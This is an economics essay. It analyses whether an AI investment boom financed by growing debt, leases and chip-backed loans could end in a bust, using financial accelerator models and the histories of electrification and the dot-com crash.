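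If the company had debts of 20 instead of 60, the same fall in asset values would cut its equity by only 6.25%, and it would have to sell only 1.25 of assets to restore its leverage. In general, the required sale equals the loss times (leverage − 1), so doubling leverage from 1.25 to 2.5 makes the sale six times as large. With debts of 80, the company would have to sell 20, a fifth of everything it owned.

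Forced selling by many companies at once can become a fire sale. Whether a borrower has to sell can depend as much on the terms of its debt as on the amount. A company whose bonds mature in ten years can let its leverage rise and wait for prices to recover, as long as it can pay the interest, but a fund can't wait if its lender can demand more collateral the next morning.

### Why credit costs more when asset prices fall

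Falling asset prices can hurt even companies that don't sell any assets, because weaker finances make borrowing more expensive. In 1999, the economists Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist built the standard model of this feedback, which is called the financial accelerator.

In the model, a firm buys K units of capital at a price of Q each. It pays part of the cost, QK, from its own net worth, N, and borrows the rest. The lender can't tell how well the firm has done without paying for an investigation, which represents the costs of bankruptcy. It therefore asks for a fixed repayment, D, and investigates only if the firm doesn't pay, in which case it takes whatever is left. If V is the eventual value of the firm's assets, μ is the share that bankruptcy destroys and r is the safe interest rate, the lender breaks even when:

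D · P(V ≥ D) + (1−μ) · E(V | V < D) · P(V < D) = (1+r)(QK − N)

The left side is what the lender expects to receive from both firms that repay and firms that fail, and the right side is what the lender could earn by lending the same amount safely.

The table applies this to a firm whose assets cost 100. A year later, the assets are equally likely to be worth any amount in the range shown. Bankruptcy destroys 20% of their remaining value, and the safe interest rate is zero.

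| Value of assets after a year | Loan | Interest rate | Chance of default | Expected bankruptcy costs (share of loan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 160 | 70 | 3.4% | 12% | 2.3% |
| 60 to 160 | 80 | 10.1% | 28% | 5.2% |
| 40 to 180 | 70 | 12.3% | 28% | 4.7% |

Much of the interest only makes up for the times when the lender gets back less than it lent. The real extra cost of borrowing is the value destroyed in bankruptcy, shown in the last column. The firm pays this cost on average, because the lender has to break even. The cost more than doubles when the firm borrows 80 instead of 70.

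In the full model, this premium depends only on the firm's leverage, QK/N, and rises with it. A fall in Q reduces QK and N by the same amount, but N is smaller, so it falls by a larger percentage. With leverage of 2.5, a 1% fall in Q cuts net worth by 2.5% and raises leverage by about 1.5%. The premium then rises and some investments are no longer worth making, so firms buy less capital and Q falls again.

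If each 1% fall in asset prices tightens credit enough to cause a further fall of a third of a percent, an initial 1% fall grows to 1/(1 − 1/3), or 1.5%. With leverage of 1.25, the same initial fall raises leverage by only a sixth as much as in the first case. If the feedback shrinks in proportion, the total fall is about 1.06%.

Bernanke, Gertler and Gilchrist assumed that firms borrow half the value of their capital and pay a premium of 2 percentage points a year. In their model, after an unexpected change in the central bank's interest rate, the financial accelerator made output respond about 50% more and investment about twice as much.

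Later work with US data supports the larger effect on investment more clearly than the effect on output. *Monetary Policy in an Estimated DSGE Model with a Financial Accelerator*, a Bank of Canada paper, estimated the model on data from after 1979. It found that the accelerator seems to play an important role in investment swings, but that its importance for output depends on the kind of shock.

In *Risk Shocks*, Christiano, Motto and Rostagno (2014) used the same mechanism to study changes in risk, meaning how widely the fortunes of individual firms differ, and found that these changes were the most important cause of the US business cycle. In the last row of the table, the assets are still worth 110 on average, but the wider range of values doubles the cost of borrowing 70. AI could widen the range for software companies, since any one of them might become far more valuable by using AI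 or lose all its customers to it. Lenders might then charge software companies more even if the industry's average prospects improved.

### When lenders depend on collateral

*Credit Cycles* (Kiyotaki and Moore, 1997) models an economy in which lenders can't force anyone to repay, so they lend only as much as they could recover by seizing the borrower's land. If a firm owns k units of land that will sell for q each next year, its debt with interest can't exceed q·k. After a bad harvest, firms that have borrowed up to this limit have to buy less land, so they earn less the following year and buy less land again.

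Investors expect these later cuts, so the price of land falls immediately to reflect all of them. Kiyotaki and Moore found that their effect on the price equals the effect of the first year's cut divided by the real interest rate. At an interest rate of 5%, the effect of the later cuts is 20 times as large.

The factor is so large because the model makes extreme assumptions: the supply of land is fixed, borrowers always borrow as much as they can, and everyone foresees future prices perfectly after the first shock. When Kiyotaki and Moore let only some firms invest each year, the immediate effect was smaller but could build up over time, and recessions could lead to booms and then to more recessions.

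They also considered assets that nobody else would buy. Lenders won't accept these as security, so firms borrow less and a shock does less immediate damage, though its effects last longer. This should make highly specialised equipment, such as AI chips, less dangerous than land or houses, but only if lenders recognise that it will be hard to resell.

Minsky's idea that calm encourages borrowing can hold even if everyone understands the risks. In a 2014 model by the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov, specialist investors borrow more when outside shocks become smaller, so the risk from forced selling remains and can even increase. They called this the volatility paradox. The investors normally have enough equity to absorb small losses, but after a run of losses they have to sell, and a shock of the same size then does much more damage.

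### From profits to bonds

In 2025 AI companies still met most of their capital expenditure from cash flow, according to the Bank of England's *All chips in!*, which expected debt to become much more important. That has now happened. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reported Federal Reserve figures showing that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 by October. In all of 2023 they issued $130 billion. Such debt grew from less than 6% of investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies to about 31%. (Investment-grade borrowers are those that rating agencies consider unlikely to default.)

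The Bank of England's figures look much smaller, but they aren't directly comparable with the Fed's. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank estimated hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's total but only about 8% of investment-grade issuance. The Bank counted only the hyperscalers' bonds and compared them with issuance worldwide, while the Fed also counted other kinds of borrowers and debt, and left banks out of the total.

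The largest companies can probably carry this debt. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expected the debt of the seven largest AI firms to exceed $800 billion by the end of 2026, which is little more than the hyperscalers' capital expenditure in that year. If returns on AI were disappointing, they could stop building and use the savings to repay the debt. Their suppliers would have more trouble. The BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026) identified the engineering and construction contractors that build data centres as especially exposed, because their finances are comparatively weak and they depend on the hyperscalers' orders.

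### Leases and other promises

The seven companies have also promised large payments that don't yet count as debt. Lichtenberg reported that they had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not started, and had made more than $2 trillion of other commitments. The other commitments include contracts to pay for goods or services whether or not the companies use them, and guarantees of the future value of equipment.

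Other central banks have produced similar totals. The Bank of England put the hyperscalers' potential exposure, including debt they have already issued, at slightly more than $4 trillion (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). The ECB counted more than $4 trillion of commitments outside the companies' balance sheets (Lichtenberg, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, 2026).

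These totals overstate the possible losses. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt the Fed's figure from company filings and found that most of it consisted of the firms' own leases and orders, while guarantees for other companies made up only about 4%. A company that has ordered $100 billion of computing power and needs only 70% of it has wasted up to $30 billion. The totals also count payments due over many years as if they were all due today. A lease that costs $100 billion in equal payments over 15 years is worth about $65 billion now at an interest rate of 6%.

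Even so, leases make companies less flexible. A hyperscaler that owns its data centres and has no debt can stop spending when demand falls, but one that leases them has to keep paying rent.

Some leases let the hyperscaler leave early, which moves the risk to the developer and its lenders. For example, a developer might build a data centre for $10 billion, $8 billion of it borrowed, and lose its tenant after five years. If the site is then worth $5 billion and the developer still owes $7 billion, the developer loses its entire investment and the lenders lose $2 billion. Leaving early protects the hyperscaler, but the loss to the economy is just as large, and the lenders may be less able to bear it.

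The BIS noted that companies disclose little about the terms of these deals, and that borrowers could have pledged the same asset to more than one lender. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the risk in a given lease the tenant bears.

### Chips as collateral

Used AI chips are poor collateral, because newer chips soon outperform them and few companies have the buildings and power supply to run thousands of them. By Kiyotaki and Moore's reasoning, lenders should therefore lend little against chips. But chip makers often guarantee the chips' resale value to help customers borrow, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary of the Fed's report.

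Suppose a company buys chips for $100 million, and lenders expect the chips to resell for $45 million a year later. At an interest rate of 10%, lenders would advance about $41 million. If the chip maker guarantees a resale value of $80 million, lenders can safely advance about $73 million, almost twice as much, as long as they trust the guarantee. If the company fails and the chips do sell for $45 million, the chip maker has to pay the $35 million difference.

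Resale prices are likely to fall when demand for chips is weak, so the chip maker would have to pay out on the guarantee just as its own sales were dropping. Circular deals make this worse, because if a customer that the chip maker partly owns failed, the chip maker could lose its investment and future orders and also have to pay out on the guarantee.

### Who would bear the losses

High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, hold most of the riskier debt of data-centre developers. BIS found that private credit funds had quadrupled their lending to AI and IT companies in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. These loans were larger than those to other industries but had similar terms, so the funds may not have priced the risk carefully.

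Some of these funds were already under pressure in the first half of 2026, as investors in funds open to ordinary savers asked to withdraw more money. Some funds sold assets to meet these requests, although their contracts did not require them to.

Banks are also exposed. The Fed estimated that the largest US banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit, utilities and related borrowers, as Lichtenberg reported. A 5% loss would be about $50 billion, which they could probably absorb, since 樊 reports that US banks' capital ratios are near historical highs. The ECB judged in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that a fall in AI-related assets would not hurt euro-area banks much directly, but that losses could reach them through their links with funds and insurers.

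Markets have already coped with some shocks. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described repeated swings in what investors expected AI companies to earn, and found that the effects on other markets had been limited. According to BIS, US shares fell 8% after the war with Iran began in February 2026 but recovered without a credit crisis. These were small tests, though, because neither involved a lasting fall in AI investment.

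### Imports and share prices in a bust

The most detailed estimate of a bust's effect on US output suggests a mild slowdown. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to compare the actual economy with one without the AI boom. By the third quarter of 2026, data centres alone had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Data centres and the accompanying rise in share prices had together raised GDP by about 0.6% and reduced unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

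Data centres have a small effect mainly because so much of their equipment is imported. Spending on data centres and computing equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP for American producers. The import share ranges from about 90% for computers to 10% for construction.

Higher interest rates also limited the boom's effect. In the simulation, the Fed responds to the extra demand by raising rates, which discourages house building and other investment. Consistent with this, private investment other than data centres and computing equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, though high interest rates had other causes, such as energy prices. In a bust, lower rates would limit the effect by helping other industries to expand.

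People who own shares tend to spend more when share prices rise, which economists call a wealth effect. In Furman's rounded figures, the stock market added about as much to GDP as data centres did but accounted for about two thirds of the fall in unemployment. He concluded that the stock market mattered more.

By a rough calculation, the wealth effect can easily exceed the direct effect of a fall in data-centre spending. If the extra spending on data centres, about $430 billion a year, disappeared entirely, US producers would lose about $110 billion of sales. If households spend 3 cents less a year for every dollar they lose on shares, a fairly typical estimate, a loss of about $3.6 trillion, less than Nvidia's market value in late 2025, would reduce their spending by the same amount.

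Share prices also affect spending more than they used to. BIS found that the value of US households' shares had more than doubled relative to their income since 2010. If households cut spending by 3 cents for each dollar their shares lose, a 20% fall in the market would reduce spending by 0.6% of income when their shares are worth one year's income, and by 1.2% when they are worth two years' income.

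### How large could a bust be?

In Furman's model, booms and busts have nearly equal and opposite effects. If the data-centre boom ended and share prices lost their AI gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. The first-year drop is only about a third of the standard deviation of annual growth since 1984. Furman stressed that this was one model and not definitive.

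Other estimates depend mostly on how far share prices fall and whether credit becomes harder to get. The IMF estimated in January 2026 that a moderate fall in AI share prices, combined with tighter credit, would reduce global growth by about 0.4 percentage points. In an October 2025 essay for The Economist, Gopinath estimated that a fall in share prices as large as the dot-com crash would cost American households more than $20 trillion and reduce US growth by about 2 percentage points, even before any fall in investment.

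Gopinath's figure is four times Furman's, mainly because she assumes a much larger loss, since investors in a general crash also sell shares that have little to do with AI. The two figures don't really contradict each other, as her estimate implies that households cut their spending by 3 to 4 cents for each dollar lost, which is close to the usual assumption. Her case may be less likely than Furman's, but it is plausible, because US share prices fell by about half between 2000 and 2002.

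Rising interest rates could trigger such a crash even if AI met expectations. At an interest rate of 5%, a profit of $100 in ten years is worth $61 today, but at 6% it is worth only $56, a fall of 9%. The same rise takes less than 1% off the value of a profit due next year. AI companies' share prices depend heavily on distant profits, so they are especially sensitive to interest rates. The risk assessment in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (October 2026) included a scenario of trouble in commodity and bond markets. A shock of that kind could reduce AI investment while also raising energy bills.

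The historical record is gloomier than the simulations. The BIS pointed out that the canal, railway, electrification and dot-com booms all ended with falling investment and a recession. But it chose these examples because they resemble a feared AI bust, so they don't show how often investment booms end badly.

### Credit freezes

Furman's simulation doesn't include the possibility that lenders stop lending to sound companies, which the financial accelerator can cause. The firm in the table borrowed 80 when its assets were equally likely to be worth anything from 60 to 160. Suppose that a year later, when it needs to renew the loan, the range has fallen to 40 to 140. Its assets are still worth 90 on average, more than it owes. But no interest rate would let a lender break even on a loan of 80, because a higher rate would make the firm more likely to go bankrupt. The most that any lender would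 offer is about 75, so the firm fails unless it can find another 5 elsewhere.

Busts can be sharper than booms because a firm's borrowing premium can fall only to zero when its prospects improve, but can rise steeply when they worsen, until the firm can't borrow at all. A model that treats upturns and downturns as symmetric will underestimate a severe bust, even if it describes small fluctuations well.

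Secrecy could spread the problem to healthy borrowers. Suppose one of ten private credit funds has made bad AI loans and will lose half its value, but nobody knows which one. An investor in any of the funds faces an expected loss of 5% and may prefer to withdraw. If investors do withdraw, all ten funds have to raise cash and stop making new loans, including the nine that made no bad AI loans. Lichtenberg reported Barr's warning that opacity can make sell-offs worse because it is "hard to know where risk resides".

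Many of the companies that would lose credit have little to do with AI. Private credit funds lend to small and medium-sized firms, which BIS noted account for a large share of new jobs. A freeze that cut private investment outside computing by 10% would reduce spending by 1.6% of GDP, more than twice the effect of the whole AI boom in Furman's simulation. Because less of this investment is spent on imported equipment, more of the loss would fall on American workers.

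I think a mild slowdown would still be the more likely result if the boom ended now, because the hyperscalers earn large profits and banks have plenty of capital. Both the direct effect of a bust and the financial risk would grow if the boom continued. Furman estimated that if data-centre spending kept rising by half a percent of GDP a year, it would be adding about 0.7% to GDP by the end of 2028, more than twice as much as in 2026. If companies borrowed most of the extra money, more lenders would be relying on the same AI revenue by then.

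## What electrification and the IT boom did to the business cycle

In the United States, share prices collapsed after both electrification in the early twentieth century and the IT boom of the late 1990s. Output fell by about a quarter after the 1929 crash, but the recession after the crash that began in 2000 was so mild that output still grew in 2001 as a whole. Both technologies had lasting value, so the difference must come from something else, such as who had borrowed and how banks and governments reacted.

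### How factories switched to electricity

In a nineteenth-century factory, a steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts that ran along the ceilings. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole building.

Factories began to use electric motors in about 1883, but at first most owners just replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) shows why this made little difference to productivity. Even owners who went further and gave each group of machines its own motor typically saved only 20–25% of their coal. Fuel was at most about 3% of production costs, so this cut total costs by less than 1%.

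The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes where the shafts had been, and build lighter factories on a single floor. Manufacturers often reported 20–30% more output from the same space, machines and workers. But the full benefit usually required a new building, and few owners would scrap a factory that still worked. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), where he suggested computers might be slow to raise productivity for similar reasons.

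The table, based on Devine's figures for US manufacturing, shows how long the gains took to arrive.

| Decade | Electricity's share of factory power | Growth in output per hour (% a year) | Growth in output per unit of capital (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | Under 5% to 25% | 1.3 | −1.6 |
| 1909–1919 | 25% to just over 50% | 1.1 | −1.9 |
| 1919–1929 | Just over 50% to 78% | 5.6 | 4.3 |

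Electricity spread at a fairly even pace for thirty years, but productivity jumped only in the last ten. The economy was still recovering from the First World War in 1919, which makes that year an awkward starting point, so David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) compared trends in output per hour. It still found that growth rose from 1.5% a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1% in 1919–1929. The increase occurred in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

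Electricity was probably not the only cause. Mass immigration from Europe ended during the First World War, and by the 1920s the hourly wage of industrial workers was 50–70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to use labour more efficiently, and David and Wright argue that electrification and higher wages reinforced each other.

Factories got these gains without an investment boom. Between 1919 and 1929 their output rose 64%, while their capital rose only 8% and hours worked fell 5%. Electric utilities did the heavy spending on electrification, and factories increasingly bought power from them instead of running their own generators. Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment* reports that purchased electricity drove 44% of factory motor capacity in 1914 and 64% in 1929.

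### Was the economy more volatile while electricity spread?

By the usual dates, the United States entered eight recessions between 1900 and 1928, compared with four between 1984 and 2025. The early data are too poor to support much of a comparison, so these counts are only weak evidence that the economy was very unstable during electrification.

Nobody compiled full national accounts or ran regular unemployment surveys before the 1930s. Economists later estimated total output from surviving records, which mostly covered goods, and often assumed that the rest of the economy moved in proportion. But services are steadier than goods. If goods output falls by 10% in a slump and total output falls by 6%, such an estimate will show a 10% fall in total output, which overstates the drop by two thirds.

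The economist Christina Romer measured how much poor data exaggerated early swings in unemployment. She couldn't produce good data for 1900, so in *Spurious Volatility in Historical Unemployment Data* (1986) she applied the old methods to records from after 1945. The resulting series was about as volatile as the existing series for 1900–1930, although properly measured postwar unemployment was much steadier. Much of the apparent calming of the economy after the Second World War therefore came from better statistics.

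Nathan Balke and Robert Gordon disagreed with Romer about output. In 1989 they added early records on construction, transport and communications, and concluded that output before the First World War had been about as volatile as the older estimates implied. The estimates differ widely even for single recessions. In the slump of 1920–21, output fell by 6.9% according to the traditional Commerce Department series, 3.5% according to Balke and Gordon's, and 2.4% according to Romer's.

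Estimates of a single recession can differ by a factor of almost three, so no one can tell whether electrification made the economy a fifth more or a fifth less volatile. But the Great Depression was so deep that every series shows it clearly.

### Samuel Insull and the utility boom

Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main power company, did more than almost anyone to make electricity cheap. He built very large power stations and looked for customers who needed power at different times of day, such as streetcar companies, so that his generators were rarely idle. *From Insull to Enron* (2005) reports that his price fell from 20 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1892 to 2.5 cents in 1909.

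In 1912 Insull set up Middle West Utilities, a holding company (one whose main business is owning controlling stakes in other companies), to buy power companies outside Chicago. Its financing gave him complete control while he put up a disproportionately small part of the money. Within five years the group covered 400 communities in 13 states. Other utility owners set up similar holding companies, and 40 of these companies controlled almost nine tenths of the country's power output by 1931.

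Holding companies served a real economic purpose by financing large stations and long transmission lines, which local power companies were often too small to fund. David and Wright list this flow of capital as one reason electricity became cheap enough for factories. By the late 1920s, electric utilities were investing roughly 1% of GDP a year.

The danger came from stacking one indebted company on top of another. Suppose a power company earns 8 million dollars a year before interest and owes 4 million in interest. The holding company that owns it receives the other 4 million and owes 2 million in interest on its own bonds. A second holding company owns the first, receives the remaining 2 million and owes 1 million in interest. If the power company's earnings fall by 10%, the second holding company's profit falls by 80%, from 1 million to 200,000 dollars. If earnings fall by 15%, the second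 holding company can't pay its interest, even though the power company still earns 1.7 times its own interest.

Insull's group was worth about $4 billion at its height and included more than 85 companies, according to EBSCO. Its revenue began to fall in 1929, but the group did not collapse until 1932. Insull's investment companies had borrowed from banks and pledged shares as security, and by then the shares were worth too little to cover the loans. But Time's *Business* reported during the crisis that the three large Chicago operating companies were still earning nearly as much as ever.

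The collapse came almost three years after the economy had turned down, so it can't have started the Depression. But it shows that investors can lose a lot of money on a technology even while its customers are still paying their bills.

### Did electrification cause the Great Depression?

US output fell by about 26% between 1929 and 1933, and electrification can explain only a small part of that. If utilities had stopped investing, and each dollar they cut had reduced spending elsewhere by another dollar, output would have fallen by about 2%. Demand for electricity also fell less than demand for most things. Utilities generated about 14% less power in 1932 than in 1929, while industrial production fell by around half.

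Money and banking explain much more. About 9,000 banks failed between 1930 and 1933, which destroyed savings and cut off credit to borrowers who had no other lender. The money supply shrank by about a third. Consumer prices fell by about a quarter, so people with debts fixed in dollars had to sell about a third more goods or labour to repay them.

The gold standard made it harder for governments to respond. Under it, each country promised to exchange its currency for gold at a fixed rate, so a central bank that cut interest rates risked losing its gold. After Britain abandoned the system in September 1931, the Federal Reserve raised rates during the slump to protect the dollar. *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s* (1985), by Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs, found that European countries that left gold earlier generally recovered sooner. Differences in electrification don't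 explain that pattern.

Electrification may still have helped cause the crash of 1929. Rapid productivity growth gave investors a good reason to expect higher profits, and utility holding companies were among the most popular shares of the boom. But a crash in technology shares doesn't have to lead to a depression, and the one that began in 2000 didn't.

### Productivity growth in the 1930s

Productivity kept rising through the Depression, possibly faster than in the 1920s. Field (2003), in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, calculated that total factor productivity outside farming grew by 2.3% a year from 1929 to 1941, compared with 2.0% from 1919 to 1929. At electric utilities, growth rose from 2.5% to 5.6% a year.

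The choice of final year matters a great deal because half-empty factories and trains make productivity look worse than the technology allows. An earlier study by John Kendrick stopped in 1937, when 14% of the labour force was out of work, and found productivity growth of only 1.6% a year for the private economy. Field chose 1941 because the economy was much closer to full employment by then and most wartime spending was still to come.

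The gains also spread beyond the factories. *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years* (Field, 2006) found that manufacturing produced 83% of productivity growth in the 1920s but only 48% from 1929 to 1941. Field credits the last stage of factory electrification, new roads and other public works, and a surge in industrial research. *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (Field, 2026) reports that employment in research and development rose from 6,274 people in 1927 to 27,777 in 1940. Field now puts productivity growth in these years at almost 3% a year. Much of the difference from his earlier figure probably comes from the method of comparing output over time. According to a review from the Hoover Institution, the choice of method can move the result from 2.3% to 2.8%.

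*The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) disputes that the 1930s were the century's best years for productivity growth. It measures improvements in workers' education more carefully, which leaves less growth for technology to explain. It estimates this remaining growth at 1.9% a year for 1929–1941, compared with 2.0% for 1948–1960 and 2.2% for 1960–1973. It also finds that electricity and the other "great inventions" of the period account for just under 40% of productivity growth between 1899 and 1941, and that much of the rest came from industries such as construction, farming and food.

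After this correction, Field's claim that the 1930s set a record for productivity growth looks doubtful, but productivity still grew quickly on either estimate. That growth did not protect workers from the slump and may have slowed the recovery in jobs. In 1941 the United States produced at least a third more than in 1929 with about the same amount of labour and capital, so a return to 1929 output alone would have left millions of people without work.

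### The IT boom and telecom debt

The IT boom was much faster than electrification. About 14% of American adults used the internet in 1995, and about half did in 2000. Over the same five years, IT investment rose by 1.2% of GDP, according to IMF figures in BusinessWorld's *AI investment boom may lead to bust, but not likely systemic crisis*. It reached roughly 4.5% of GDP. Some of the spending was bound to be temporary, because firms were replacing old computers that might fail when the date changed to 2000.

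Most large technology companies financed their investment from profits or by selling shares, but telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Many of them relied on a false claim, repeated during the boom by executives and even in government reports, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The mathematicians Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko found in 1998 that it was doubling about once a year.

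The two rates require very different networks. Over three years, traffic grows almost 2,000-fold if it doubles every 100 days, but only eightfold if it doubles every year. A company that built for the faster rate could go bankrupt even if its traffic doubled every year and it was right that the internet would transform the economy.

The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. WorldCom, one of the largest telecom companies, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 with about $41 billion of debt, after its managers hid billions of dollars of costs. It was then the largest bankruptcy in US history.

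The wider economy was in recession only from March to November 2001, even though the 11 September attacks added another shock. Output fell by well under 1% from its peak. Business investment fell by about 9% over 2001 and 2002, but consumers kept spending.

The labour market did much worse than output. Employers kept cutting jobs until August 2003, almost two years after the recession officially ended, and employment did not return to its earlier peak until early 2005. The disturbance looks small when measured by the standard deviation of GDP growth, but it lasted four years for people looking for work.

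### Why the 2001 recession was mild

American shares lost roughly $7 trillion in value between 2000 and 2002. If households cut spending by 3 cents a year for each dollar they lose, the cut comes to about $210 billion a year, or 2% of GDP. A cut that large in a single year could have caused a serious recession by itself.

Several things softened the dot-com crash's effect on the economy. The stock losses built up over two and a half years, and many families gained from rising house prices in the meantime. The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, which helped people buy houses and cars, and Congress cut taxes.

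Who bore the losses also mattered. People who had bought shares with their own money became poorer, but no lender could force them to sell. Lenders lost heavily on telecom debt, but bond funds, insurers and pension funds held much of it, and banks had enough capital to absorb their share of the losses.

The 2008 crisis shows how much it can matter who bears a loss. Early in the crisis, people expected mortgage losses of a few hundred billion dollars. Markus Brunnermeier pointed out in *Deciphering the Liquidity and Credit Crunch 2007–2008* (2009) that these were no larger than the losses from a 2–3% fall in the stock market, but many of them fell on heavily indebted banks and funds.

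Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, used this reasoning in October 2025 to argue that an AI bust would probably not cause a financial crisis. BusinessWorld quotes him saying AI investment was "not financed by debt". That reasonably described the largest companies at the time, but heavy borrowing in 2026 has made the comparison with 2001 less reassuring.

### Can shares crash because a technology succeeds?

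IT went on raising productivity after the crash. Output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, about 3% a year from 1996 to 2000, and slightly faster from 2001 to 2004. Some of the growth after 2000 came from firms laying people off and getting the same work from the rest, but companies were also learning to use the systems they had bought during the boom. Unused fibre later let internet companies expand cheaply.

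*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) explains how rational investors could have abandoned technology shares just as the technology was proving its worth. In the paper's model, a new technology starts on a small scale because nobody knows how productive it is. Investors learn from its early results, and if these are good enough, the whole economy adopts it.

The risk of owning the technology's shares changes as widespread adoption becomes more likely. While the technology is used on a small scale, its failure would hurt a few companies but leave investors' other income untouched, so investors accept a modest return for holding the shares. Once the whole economy is likely to depend on it, a disappointment would reduce the value of their shares and the rest of their wealth at the same time, so they demand a higher return and pay less for the shares.

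This can produce a boom and a crash without any bad news about profits. The price of a share equals next year's dividend divided by the difference between the return investors require and the growth rate of dividends. Suppose investors expect a dividend of $4 next year, growing by 2% a year after that, and require a return of 6%. The share is worth 4/0.04, or $100. If good results raise the expected dividend to $6, the price rises to $150. If wide adoption then makes investors require 9%, the price falls to 6/0.07, or about $86, even though they still expect the $6 dividend.

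Investors in the model can't profit by predicting the crash because they don't know whether the technology will catch on. If it doesn't, it stays small and nobody calls it a revolution. People looking back pick out the technologies that succeeded, so they see a pattern that investors couldn't see at the time.

The evidence fits the model fairly well. Between 1997 and 2002, Nasdaq shares became three times as volatile and twice as sensitive to movements in the overall market, while older companies' shares became twice as volatile. American railway shares fell more than other shares in the years up to 1857, which is when Pástor and Veronesi think it became clear that railways would spread across the country.

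But the model's date of adoption comes largely from the share prices it is supposed to explain. Its date for the full adoption of the internet is 2002, when share prices reached their lowest point, though most large firms were already using the internet. Plain over-optimism and fraud, as at WorldCom, also contributed to the dot-com boom. The model is most useful as a warning that a fall in AI share prices would not prove AI had failed.

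### Do technology booms usually end in recession?

The BIS cited four booms as warnings for AI: American canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s and the internet in the 1990s. Recessions followed, but it is harder to establish how far the end of each boom caused them.

Railways are the strongest case. Spending on them peaked in 1847 at about 7% of Britain's GDP, a far larger share than electric utilities took in the 1920s. Railway shares had peaked in 1845, but companies kept building the lines they had started, so spending rose for another two years. Bad harvests added to the problem by forcing Britain to pay for imported grain with gold.

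The American canal boom contributed to debts that eight states failed to pay in the early 1840s, but falling cotton prices and tighter credit from London also helped cause the slump.

Electrification fits the claim worst. The BIS comparison represents that boom with all US private fixed investment from 1921, including houses, offices and car factories. That investment was about 14% of GDP in 1929, while the electric utilities' part was only about 1%. The AI series covers only the hyperscalers. A fall in total private fixed investment is almost the same thing as a recession, but hyperscaler investment could fall without one.

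Business investment falls in nearly every recession, whatever the cause. Any investment boom that lasts until the next recession will therefore seem to have caused it, even if an oil shock or a banking panic was responsible.

People are also more likely to remember booms that ended in recession. For example, if half of all large technology booms ended in recession, and historians remembered 90% of those but only 20% of the others, 82% of the remembered booms would have ended in recession. Even without this bias, four cases are very few. If the true chance of a recession were just under one half, all four booms would still end in recession about 5% of the time.

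Many booms have ended without a recession. Pástor and Veronesi mention the electronics shares of the early 1960s and the biotechnology shares of the 1980s. Most biotechnology shares lost three quarters of their value in the second half of the 1980s, but the US economy grew until 1990. These industries were small, so they are weak evidence about AI. Shale oil is a better comparison. American investment in oil and gas wells fell by more than half between 2014 and 2016 after the oil price collapsed, and many drillers went bankrupt. Industrial production fell, but there was no general recession. Smartphones and cloud computing spread through most of the economy in the 2010s without any comparable bust.

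A technology boom does not have to end in a recession, but the risk of one grows with the size of the boom, and the AI boom is much larger than it was a year ago.

### How large is the AI boom by comparison?

Furman estimates that spending on data centres and computing equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend in the third quarter of 2026. This makes the IMF's October 2025 comparison with the IT boom out of date. BusinessWorld reported then that the IMF estimated AI investment had risen by less than 0.4% of GDP since 2022, a third of the rise in IT investment between 1995 and 2000.

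The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one measures a rise over time and the other a departure from trend. The hyperscalers' budgets suggest an even larger increase, from about 0.6% of GDP in 2022 to a forecast 2.4% in 2026, though they spend some of that money abroad. On either measure, the AI boom has at least matched the IT boom, in four years instead of five.

An AI bust might also leave behind less equipment of lasting use than earlier busts did. Power stations from the 1920s and fibre from the 1990s remained useful for decades, so later owners could buy them cheaply. A data centre's buildings and power connections could last as long, but its chips, which are much of the cost, would be obsolete within several years. Productivity could still grow after a bust because software and practical experience would survive, but less of the growth would come from cheap equipment.

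The table compares the two earlier booms with the AI boom up to late 2026.

| | Electrification | IT boom | AI boom so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of adoption | Under 5% to 78% of factory power in 30 years | 14% to about half of US adults online in 5 years | Nearly nine in ten significant euro-area banks use generative AI, 4 years after ChatGPT |
| Peak investment | About 1% of GDP a year by electric utilities | About 4.5% of GDP, up 1.2 points in 5 years | 1.3% of GDP above trend |
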